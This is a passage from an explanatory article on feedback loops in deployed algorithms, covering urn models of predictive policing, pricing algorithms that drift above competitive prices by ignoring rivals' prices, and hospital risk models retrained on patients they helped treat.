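2. The patrol finds an incident with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If it finds one, add another ball of that colour.

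An area's share of the balls is therefore both its estimated share of crime and its share of patrols. The goal is for an area with 60% of the crime to get 60% of the patrols.

Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding an incident in either area, but the urn starts with 60 balls for area A and 40 for area B. Of the next 1,000 patrols, about 600 go to A and find about 60 incidents, and about 400 go to B and find about 40. The urn then holds about 120 balls for A and 80 for B, so A's share is still about 60%. A gets spurious credit for its extra patrols because the urn counts incidents without dividing by patrols, just as a video site can count views without dividing by the number of times it showed each video.

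With equal rates, A's share moves up or down by chance early on and then settles at a random value, with no tendency towards 50%. That value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with 60 and 40 balls, A's final share will usually lie between 50% and 70%. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

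When the rates differ, the share of the area with more crime tends to 100%, however small the difference. Ensign and colleagues give the example of 10% against 11%. New balls arrive in the ratio $n_A\lambda_A : n_B\lambda_B$, where $n$ is an area's current number of balls and $\lambda$ its crime rate, so an area with a higher rate gains an advantage that compounds. The following table starts with ten balls of each colour, sets the rates at 10% for A and 20% for B, and ignores chance:

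| Patrols so far | Balls for A | Balls for B | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 1,050 | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| 4,800 | 90 | 810 | 90% |

B has two thirds of the crime, so the urn reaches the right division after about 250 patrols and then goes past it.

B's share can approach 100% extremely slowly. By the same calculation, with rates of 10% and 11%, it would take about 13,400 patrols to reach 60%, or 37 years at one patrol a day. Over any realistic period, the starting record and early luck would matter more than a difference that small. The share changes faster in an urn that discards old balls, because each new incident makes up a larger part of the record. PredPol's model also gives incidents less weight as they age.

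### Crimes that residents report

Reports come in from both areas every day, wherever the patrol is. Let $w_d$ be the weight of discovered incidents in the data and $w_r$ the weight of reported ones, with $w_d + w_r = 1$. If officers and residents both detect crime at its true rate, B's long-run share of patrols, $b$, has to equal B's share of new records:

$$b = \frac{\lambda_B(w_d b + w_r)}{\lambda_B(w_d b + w_r) + \lambda_A\big(w_d(1-b) + w_r\big)}$$

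This rearranges Ensign and colleagues' result. With the rates from the table, B should get 66.7% of the patrols. It gets 91% if reports carry a tenth of the weight, 73% if they carry half, and 67.5% if they carry nine tenths. Reports keep adding balls for A even when no patrol goes there, so A's share can't fall to zero. But discovered incidents still come disproportionately from B, so some of the error remains. Reports bring the urn to the correct split only if the two areas have equal crime rates.

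Residents' reports are selective too. According to the surveys Isaac cites, American victims reported 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, and non-White victims were less likely to report than others. After police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá that used only victims' reports. The software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the true crime rate. The simulation didn't include patrols, so the error came from the reports alone.

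### Discarding some of what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues' correction adds one step. When the patrol finds an incident, draw a second ball, and record the incident only if that ball has the other area's colour. If the patrol goes to A with probability $p$, the chances of a new record on a given day are

$$\text{A: } p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p$$

Both contain the factor $p(1-p)$, so new balls arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ however patrols are currently divided, and the urn's share converges to the true share.

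For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. The patrols find 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps a tenth of the incidents from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each. Like inverse propensity weighting, this corrects for uneven patrolling, but it discards records instead of reweighting them. It wastes 82 of the 100 incidents and can't correct for an area that patrols never visit.

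The rule also needs the probability of a patrol. Software that chooses areas by lottery can supply it, but PredPol selects the boxes with the highest predicted rates, and officers visit them when they have time.

### A simulation with Oakland's drug records

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of where people used drugs. The estimates came from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimated drug use was spread much more evenly.

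They then applied PredPol's published algorithm to the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The algorithm was reproducing a pattern already in the records, so this result doesn't depend on a feedback loop. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would increase recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

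Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their correction. One area had 609 past incidents and another had seven, but estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn eventually sent it all of them. When reports had equal weight, the share still settled too high, at about 66% by the formula above. With the correction, it settled near 61%. They also ran PredPol's algorithm through 300 simulated years. Its division of patrols varied widely from run to run without the correction, and varied around the correct value with it.

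PredPol's defence was that it didn't predict drug crimes. The company told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing*, that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. This defence accepts the mechanism but limits it to crimes the product doesn't predict. Critics of Lum's Oakland analysis also objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. The distinction probably matters little for drug offences, since there is often no victim to call the police.

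### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, answered with data from a randomised trial. Brantingham and Mohler disclosed in the published article that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol. The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers got a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The map was randomly chosen to come from either the algorithm or a police analyst, and officers didn't know which. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims' reports.

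Across whole divisions, the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled under the algorithm (the North Hollywood figures are adjusted for an unequal number of days):

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts' boxes | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm's boxes |
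|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better predictions, since the algorithm's boxes contained two to three times as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were lower in Foothill and not significantly different in the other two divisions.

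The evidence on race is weaker than the division-wide result suggests. Only 3% of arrests on analysts' days and 6% on the algorithm's days took place inside the boxes, so even a large change there would barely affect the totals. Within the boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182, of Latinos from 67 to 112, and of white people from 20 to 32. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with so few arrests of white people, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

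The study also compared the software with human analysts, whose maps may have had the same bias. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether arrests were biased under both methods. They had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. They also warn that the result may not hold if the software learns from arrests or from crimes that police can choose to pursue.

The trial also did not test the feedback loop. The method changed at random from day to day, and both methods used crime records from the same divisions. If the algorithm's patrols had distorted those records, the distortion could have reached the analysts' maps too. A/B tests of recommenders that share their data have the same problem. To test the loop, a trial would have to keep whole areas on one method for months and base each method's predictions only on records from its own areas.

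### What patrols do to the records

A feedback loop requires that records influence patrols, which is the purpose of the software, and that patrols influence records. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured the second effect in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes being predicted, which changed the boxes sent to officers. PredPol kept computing the old boxes, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar ones that the software had selected but never sent out.

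Listing a box for officers to patrol reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 30%. But calls about gunshots rose by 0.58 per 1,000 boxes per shift, slightly more than the average of 0.49 for such boxes. Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker. The effect on later patrols therefore depends on the type of crime. The software would send patrols elsewhere if recorded burglaries fell, but it also used gunshot calls for its predictions, so a rise in those calls would bring patrols back. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, so the estimates measure the effect of telling officers to patrol a box.

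This is good field evidence that patrols change the data, but the claim that patrols become more concentrated over many rounds still rests on models. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days in Baltimore using real crime records. Under PredPol's algorithm, patrols became more unevenly distributed relative to crime in all eight settings they tried. Under a conventional map of the past month's crimes, the same happened in six, so older methods can produce the loop too. Patrols mostly shifted towards White neighbourhoods when the algorithm used all types of crime, and towards Black ones when it used only aggravated assaults. The simulation left out any deterrent effect of patrols, which Jabri found to be substantial.

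Outsiders have little chance of testing this in real cities. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found persistent differences in race and income between targeted neighbourhoods and others. Those differences could come from a feedback loop, old bias in the records or real differences in crime. Patrol data would help to separate these explanations, but only one of 38 police agencies supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in the areas PredPol had flagged, according to Gizmodo, The Markup's partner in the investigation.

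### Use in 2025 and 2026

The law professor Andrew Ferguson says in the US National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that many of the early programmes have ended or changed, but that predictive analytics are now a common part of everyday police systems. Some designers exclude data that police generate. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe describes an experiment in Philadelphia that used only victims' reports. Marked patrol cars reduced property crime by 31%, which amounted to only three crimes over three months in three patrolled areas. Violent crime didn't change. The R Street Institute, in *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), calls the results of predictive policing mixed in some applications and urges police forces to confirm that their tools work.

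Predictive policing now targets people as well as places. *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (Techdirt, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that the US Border Patrol analyses people's financial activity and other data to suggest drivers for local police to pull over. Officers can find contraband only in the cars they stop. If the Border Patrol uses those finds to choose future targets, it will need some random stops for comparison, which would mean stopping drivers nobody suspects of anything.

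## Pricing algorithms that mistake a rival's price for their own effect

Many online shops let software set their prices. The software tries different prices, records the sales at each one, and estimates how much price affects sales. But sales also depend on what other shops charge, which the software may not record.

Suppose two shops that sell similar kettles happen to raise their prices in the same week. Neither loses many customers, because the other shop has become more expensive too. If each shop's pricing program uses only that shop's prices and sales, it can't account for the rival's increase, so it will wrongly estimate that buyers care little about price and will raise the price again.

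### The size of the error

Let a seller's true sales be

$$q = a - b\,p + c\,p'$$

where $p$ is its own price and $p'$ is the rival's. The seller loses $b$ sales for each unit it adds to its own price and gains $c$ for each unit the rival adds. Its program leaves out the rival and fits a straight line, $q = \alpha - \beta p$, by ordinary regression. The resulting error, called omitted-variable bias, depends on the slope of the rival's price on the seller's own:

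$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(p,p')}{\text{Var}(p)}$$

If $r$ is 0.8, the rival's price has typically been 0.8 higher whenever the seller's own price was 1 higher. An increase of 1 then directly reduces the seller's sales by $b$, but the rival's increase raises them by $c \times r$. The regression therefore estimates a price sensitivity of $\beta = b - cr$ instead of $b$.

The fitted line passes through the average price and average sales, which makes its intercept $\alpha = a + c\bar p' - cr\bar p$. If the seller has no costs, the best price according to this line is $\alpha/2\beta$. Two identical sellers that settle at the same price $p$ must therefore satisfy

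$$p = \frac{a + c(1-r)p}{2(b-cr)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{a}{2b - c(1+r)}$$

With $a=10$, $b=2$ and $c=1$, the price is $10/(3-r)$:

| $r$ | Estimated sensitivity (truth: 2) | Price | Sales per seller | Revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 24.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The first row shows the competitive price, or Nash equilibrium, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone. The sellers reach it even though both regressions omit the rival's price, because the omission doesn't bias the estimated sensitivity if the two prices are unrelated. The last row shows the price a monopolist who owned both shops would set.

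In the middle row, either seller could earn 26.4 by cutting its price to 3.64, if it knew the true demand and the other stayed at 4.55. But if both learned the true demand, each would go back to earning 22.2. So this error can raise the profits of the firms that make it, at their customers' expense.

### Where the correlation comes from

This mistake can arise when both sellers use the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied two sellers that each run a standard bandit algorithm called UCB. UCB scores each possible price by its average profit so far plus a bonus, which is larger for prices it has rarely tried. It then charges the price with the highest score. Neither algorithm uses the other's prices as an input.

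They proved that when there are only two prices and no randomness in demand, the share of periods at the low price shrinks towards zero. With the prices 3.33 and 5 from the example, each seller earns 25 if both charge 5, and 22.2 if both charge 3.33. If they charge different prices, the cheaper seller earns 27.8 and the more expensive one 16.7, so the low price is better for each seller whatever the other charges. In the first two periods, each algorithm tries each price once. Whether they try them in the same order or in opposite orders, both end up with identical records, so they make the same choice in every later period. Each new profit is then either 25 or 22.2, so the algorithms come to favour the high price.

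Random variation in sales can break this lockstep by giving the two algorithms different records. Hansen and colleagues simulated 2 million periods, with 91 possible prices between $0.10 and $1.00, a competitive price of $0.40 and a monopoly price of $0.80. They varied the size of the random error in each period's profit and repeated each simulation 500 times:

| Largest random error in profit | Median price, UCB | Runs with the two prices within a cent | Median price, ε-greedy |
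|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.47 | 3% | $0.42 |
| 1 | $0.64 | 25% | $0.41 |
| 0.1 | $0.75 | 69% | $0.41 |

The last column is for a simpler algorithm that picks a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charges the one with the best average. Its prices stayed near the competitive level no matter how predictable demand was, so predictable demand isn't enough to cause the problem. The algorithms also have to explore in nearly the same pattern.

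Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, list several reasons why sellers' experiments can also coincide: marketplaces limit how often software can update prices, many sellers hire the same repricing service, and events such as Black Friday move everyone's prices at once. In their model, each seller makes small random changes around a base price, runs a regression on the latest batch of data, and moves the base price part of the way towards the estimated best price. Over time, the batches grow and the random changes shrink.

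Light and Wang prove that, if own-price effects are strong enough relative to the effects of rivals' prices, the sellers settle where each acts as if a rival would match a fixed fraction of its price changes. For sellers that don't record rivals' prices, this fraction is $r$. In one of their examples, sellers switch between a normal price and a higher test price, and $r$ is the probability that the rival is testing when the seller is, minus the probability that the rival is testing when the seller isn't. Suppose a shared service makes each of two sellers 90% likely to test in half of all periods and 10% likely in the other half. Then $r = 0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64$, and the sellers in the example settle at a price of 4.24. If their experiments are independent, $r$ is zero and the price is 3.33.

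However, independent prices at the start may not be enough. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) assume that identical firms first try independent random prices and then stop experimenting. Each firm then refits its line every period and charges the price that looks best.

Suppose both sellers in the example start with random prices that average 3. Their first regressions are nearly unbiased and correctly point to a price of about 3.25, so both sellers raise their prices. Each record now has an early stretch with both prices near 3 and a later stretch with both higher. The prices are therefore correlated, although neither seller reacted to the other. The estimated sensitivity falls, and both sellers raise their prices again. Baek and colleagues prove that once every firm's price is above its own past average, no firm can be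 the first to drop below its average, so the correlation lasts.

If the firms start with the same average price, very little random variation and a long time to run, the theory predicts the final price exactly. Firms that start below the competitive price end up at the monopoly price, so firms that begin at 3 end at 5. Firms that start between the competitive and monopoly prices stay where they started, so firms that begin at 4 remain at 4. More generally, prices end up above the competitive level if all firms start on the same side of it with sufficiently similar averages. For two firms, this condition holds for at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages.

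With realistic noise, the outcome is less certain. In 2,500 simulated runs that started just below a competitive price of 0.67, about a quarter stayed near that price and the rest moved close to the monopoly price of 1.

Baek and colleagues also simulated the Boston rental market, with 801 typical apartments, each priced by an independent firm, and 920 typical households. They assumed that actual rents were competitive, so the simulation can't be used to judge whether Boston's rents are too high. Under that assumption, monopoly rents were about 25% higher than actual rents. After 50 periods of experimenting and 450 of refitting, the median rent was above the actual one for most starting levels between 20% below and 30% above it. Most of the increase came within the first 50 periods of refitting.

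### Would sellers keep ignoring each other?

It's hard to say how many firms price this way. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate by Chen, Mislove and Wilson that only 2.4% of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon used algorithms that take rivals' prices into account. Many of the other 97.6% may have set prices by hand rather than with algorithms that ignore rivals' prices, and the data are more than ten years old.

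A different objection is that ignoring rivals' prices may be unprofitable. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026), sellers keep making random price changes while they learn. In simulations where two identical sellers reduced these changes at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. The seller that experiments more also learns to respond correctly to its rival, while the other usually goes on losing revenue. Wu and Zeevi conclude that high prices of this kind are fragile, because each seller has a reason to experiment more than the other, until both experiment permanently and prices become competitive. A seller that records its rivals' prices can let its experiments fade out, so it earns more than one that ignores them.

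This conclusion depends on sellers having already been pushed into experimenting permanently. Wu and Zeevi's comparison of strategies leaves out the market that Baek and colleagues describe, in which experiments have stopped and both firms earn more than the competitive profit. Sellers in that market could still gain by undercutting, like the seller who could earn 26.4 instead of 24.8. But high prices can last as long as nobody investigates, and a firm has little reason to investigate while its profits are rising.

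### What sales records leave open

Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in the prices of 830 best-selling Amazon products from 2014 and 2015. For many products, the correlation between the top two sellers' prices was either near 0 or near 1. As the theory predicts, the top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers where demand was steadiest, as measured by how regularly new reviews arrived.

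But Hansen and colleagues had no data on the sellers' algorithms, costs or demand, and they don't claim that their mechanism was the only possible cause. Shared suppliers or a secret agreement could also make prices move together. Software that follows rivals' prices seems a less likely explanation, because the median correlation was 0.54 for pairs in which neither seller appeared to use such software and 0.14 for pairs in which both did.

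If two prices have always moved together, sales records aren't enough to determine whether the prices are too high. Suppose both sellers in the example have always charged the same price. Each seller's sales then follow $q = 10 - p$, which fits both $b=2$, $c=1$ and $b=1$, $c=0$. In the first case, 5 is the monopoly price and the competitive price is 3.33. In the second, the sellers don't compete, and 5 is the best price for each. Adding the rival's price to the regression doesn't help, because it is always the same as the seller's own price.

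Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves a related result for algorithms whose forecasts lead to actions, with financial trading as the main example. Let the next outcome be

$$Y = \mu(H) + \beta A + \varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the history so far, $A$ is the algorithm's action, $\beta$ is now the effect of that action, and $\varepsilon$ is chance. In data from before anyone used the algorithm, $A$ is always zero, so every value of $\beta$ fits equally well. A trading program can study old prices for as long as it likes without learning how far its own purchases will move them.

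Testing on old data can make the wrong program look best. In Schmitt's example, one program forecasts the whole predictable part of a price movement and another forecasts only a quarter of it. The first is more accurate on old data. Once people trade on the forecasts, it becomes less accurate than the second if the trades it prompts cancel more than 60% of the predictable movement.

Random variation in the actions solves the problem by letting ordinary regression estimate $\beta$. Schmitt's bound on the error halves each time the data quadruples. The proof covers immediate effects that are proportional to the action, but not how competitors adapt over the following months.

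Even a reliable estimate of demand wouldn't show whether the firms had coordinated on purpose. An investigator could check whether each program receives rivals' prices, but the firms could have left those prices out deliberately. Hansen and colleagues note that firms may have a joint incentive to be "willfully misspecified".

### Random price changes and recorded rival prices

Random price changes remove the bias if they are independent of the rival's price changes and continue for long enough. Wu and Zeevi prove that constant random variation leads to competitive prices if it is large enough relative to the effect of the omitted prices. They also simulated 18 markets, each with three to ten sellers, that fell far short of this condition. In all of them, the sellers' estimated best prices still approached the competitive level.

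The random price changes have a small direct cost, which averages $b$ times their variance for each seller. If the sellers in the example draw their changes uniformly from −0.30 to 0.30, each loses 0.06 per period, less than 0.3% of its revenue at the competitive price. Sellers that had drifted up to the monopoly price would lose far more from the correction, because their revenue would fall from 25 to 22.2. The changes must also be independent across sellers, so a repricing service that runs experiments for several competitors would need to randomise each one's prices separately.

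Recording the rival's price lets the regression estimate $b$ and $c$ separately, provided the two prices don't always move together. The seller still has to experiment, but less and less over time. The main difficulty is finding rivals' prices, since, as Light and Wang point out, an Amazon seller may also compete with other websites and local shops. More rivals also make learning harder. The algorithm in *Online Price Competition under Generalized Linear Demands* (2025) has a guaranteed upper limit on lost revenue that grows with the square of the number of sellers.

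Sellers that record only some of their rivals' prices can make the opposite error. Light and Wang describe a market in which small sellers track one large seller but not each other. All the prices tend to rise together, but after the regression accounts for the large seller's price, the remaining changes in the small sellers' prices can be negatively correlated with each other. The small sellers then overestimate how much buyers care about price, and prices settle below the competitive level.

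An algorithm can also use rivals' prices to collude in a different way. Baek and colleagues cite 2020 simulations by Calvano and others in which algorithms learned to keep prices high by punishing any rival that cut its price.

*Competitive Demand Learning* (Yang, Lee and Chen, 2020) proposes that firms record each other's prices and experiment on a common schedule. It proves that prices then converge to the competitive equilibrium. However, all the firms that are still learning must follow the schedule and share their demand estimates, and a competition authority might object to either.

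## Hospital risk models retrained on patients they helped to treat

Pricing programs go wrong when their records leave out a rival's price. Hospital records can similarly leave out the treatment that clinicians gave in response to a risk model's warning. These models estimate which patients are likely to die, develop an infection or return after discharge, so that staff can step in early. Unlike the health apps in the next section, they don't choose the treatment. When the treatment works, the record shows a patient who looked dangerously ill and then recovered.

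Suppose 1,000 patients of a certain kind arrive each year, and 40% of them die without treatment. Treatment halves that risk. The model raises an alarm when it predicts a risk of 25% or more, clinicians treat everyone it flags, and engineers retrain it each year on the previous year's records:

| Year | Predicted risk | Alarm and treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | none | no | 400 |
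| 1 | 40% | yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | no | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 200 |

Every record is accurate, and the 20% learned from year 1 is the correct death rate for patients who get treatment. But in year 2 the hospital uses that rate to decide who needs treatment, so it counts the 200 survivals that treatment caused as if they would have happened without it.

The mistake is more likely in a hospital that treats more of its flagged patients. If clinicians treated 70% of them, 26% of all flagged patients would die and the retrained model would keep flagging similar patients. If clinicians treated 80%, the death rate would be 24% and the model would stop flagging them. Training on all past years instead of the latest one delays the error but doesn't prevent it. After one untreated year and four treated ones, the average death rate is 24%, and the model stops flagging these patients until new deaths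 raise the average again.

### Repeated retraining in theory

Clinicians usually respond more strongly to a higher score instead of switching treatment on and off. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, work out what happens then. They let $\rho_e$ be the predicted risk in round $e$ for a given kind of patient, and $h(\rho)$ the risk that remains once clinicians have acted on a score of $\rho$. Each retraining replaces the score with the outcome of the previous one:

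$$\rho_{e+1} = h(\rho_e)$$

A higher score brings more treatment, so $h$ slopes downwards. For example, let $h(\rho) = 0.40 - 0.5\rho$, which again turns a score of 40% into a death rate of 20%. Successive scores are then 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they settle at about 26.7%. From then on the model correctly predicts the result of its own use. But about 26.7% of these patients die, whereas 20% would have died if the hospital had kept the original model.

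Liley and colleagues prove that the scores can't settle if, near the balance point, raising a score by one point lowers the actual risk by a point or more. They then end up alternating between two values, as in the table. Even when the scores settle, the same treatment budget could generally prevent more bad outcomes.

Retraining can also distort the estimated effect of a single risk factor. In one example from Liley and colleagues, a model finds that a drug makes emergency admissions more likely, and doctors take patients off it. If engineers then retrain the model on the original prescriptions and the later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is. Better statistical methods don't solve the problem. Liley and colleagues also construct a case in which each new model would be more accurate than the last if no patients were treated, but measured accuracy falls, so a hospital might reject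 the improved version.

This analysis is theoretical and uses no field data. It assumes that each round brings new patients, that engineers discard older records, and that clinicians always respond to a given score in the same way. Real responses are less consistent, which could reduce the swings but wouldn't restore the missing information about untreated patients.

Liley and colleagues also consider adding each new model to the old ones instead of replacing them. In the example, the hospital would keep the original alarm and correctly interpret the new 20% as the risk that remains after acting on it. However, each round adds more treatment, and the cost may grow without limit. In some of the paper's examples, the scores also become chaotic.

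### Simulated deployment on 130,000 admissions

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated this feedback loop with records of 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. No hospital used the models on these patients. The team trained a model on one period, assumed that clinicians used it in the next, and changed some recorded outcomes to reflect that use before retraining. At an effectiveness of 5%, for instance, they changed death to survival for one in twenty patients whom the model had correctly predicted would die.

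They set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths and measured specificity, the share of survivors who don't trigger an alarm. In the Boston data, one retraining at 5% effectiveness reduced the specificity of a model predicting death from 0.44 to 0.27, which raised false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The version published in 2023 reports that one retraining reduced specificity by 9% to 39% of its original value. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the example above.

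A second assumption may partly explain the surprising amount of damage done by so few prevented deaths. Vaid and colleagues assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe would die because staff neglected them. In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, that adds about four deaths, while the successful warnings remove four or five. The added deaths are among people who looked healthy, so catching 90% of all deaths then requires a much lower threshold. This would also fit the modest effect of raising the warnings' effectiveness from 5% to 50%. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at 5% effectiveness and to 0.41 at 50%.

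One model can also distort the training data for a different one. In another scenario, a hospital first used a model that predicted kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury, so preventing the injury could also prevent the death. The new model's specificity was 8% lower when the first model had been 5% effective, and about 15% lower when it had been 50% effective. The new model's engineers could easily miss the cause, because the hospital had never used a model that predicted death.

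In the last scenario, two models ran at once. When clinicians act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other model's prediction becomes out of date. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, depending on how often clinicians followed the advice. This loss occurs without retraining, and taking fresh measurements before each prediction would avoid it.

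### Predictions that come true because clinicians act on them

Some hospitals do the reverse and reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients who are likely to do well. A prediction of a bad outcome can then bring that outcome about. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A medical centre that used to treat everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. It then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst outlook, even though those tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

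To add some numbers, suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common and radiotherapy doesn't affect survival with slow-growing ones:

| | Six-month survival, slow-growing | Six-month survival, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the predicted outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here the model's AUC goes up even though the new policy halves the survival of patients with fast-growing tumours.

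The reason is that AUC depends on the gap between the groups, and the gap widens whether the better-off group improves or the worse-off group deteriorates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which of these has happened in a simple setting with two kinds of patient, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
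|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case is in the top row. The example at the start of this section belongs in the bottom row, where a fall in AUC is a good sign because the treatment has brought high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would lose that benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging past deployments that nobody tested properly, and don't recommend it as a substitute for a trial. The table applies only if the mix of patients stays the same.

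Calibration, the other common check, compares predicted risks with actual frequencies. If a model is calibrated, then 40% of the patients given a 40% risk, for example, go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has done nothing useful for treatment decisions. Suppose 40% of a group died before deployment, as the model predicts. If clinicians then change the group's treatment in a way that affects survival, the death rate is no longer 40%, so the prediction is wrong. So if the prediction is still right, either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to survival.

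So stable calibration is not evidence that a model helps. A loss of calibration doesn't show whether patients are better or worse off either, although the direction of the error is a clue. If fewer flagged patients die than the model predicted, the treatment may be working, but the patients or the rest of their care may also have changed. The proof covers only a single characteristic with two values. In a model with many inputs, patients with the same score can differ, and gains for some could cancel losses for others and leave the calibration intact. The proof also assumes that the model doesn't change. A model that engineers have retrained until its predictions account for its own effect, like the one that settled at 26.7%, is calibrated for current care but not for care without the model.

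Retraining makes the self-fulfilling case worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for later patients like them. Better machines might save such patients, but the hospital would not find out, because its policy denies them the treatment. In the example with the alarm, by contrast, ending treatment exposes the true risk again.

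Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop with about 31,000 intensive care stays from Boston. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the record from survival to death, as if the patient had received only palliative care, and they then retrained the model on the altered records. The retrained model did worse than one trained only on the earliest years, although retraining was clearly better when the loop was left out.

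When clinicians always trusted the model, it wrongly flagged a larger share of survivors after each update. In a test with a simple linear model, the AUC hardly changed because the patients stayed in nearly the same order while the cut-off shifted towards the healthier ones. Training only on the latest data, often good advice when medical practice changes, was among the worst options. Keeping the original records in the training data slowed the growth in false alarms.

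The growth was also slower when clinicians followed the model only some of the time. Adam and colleagues then made clinicians' trust fall as the model made more false alarms on the original records. This worked for one type of model but not for another. The second model's rising threshold made it look better on the original records even as it learned from false deaths. They call their study a worst-case analysis because it counts every trusted false alarm as a death, whereas real patients would often survive a wrong prediction.

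### A sepsis alarm that followed clinicians' suspicions

The results on retraining so far come from theory and from simulations that alter real records by a rule. Field evidence is stronger for separate parts of the loop, including the effect of predictions on care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* that TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), reduced hospital deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. How often hospitals retrain on the resulting records is less clear. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 review of models in use, found that many had no strategy for updating.

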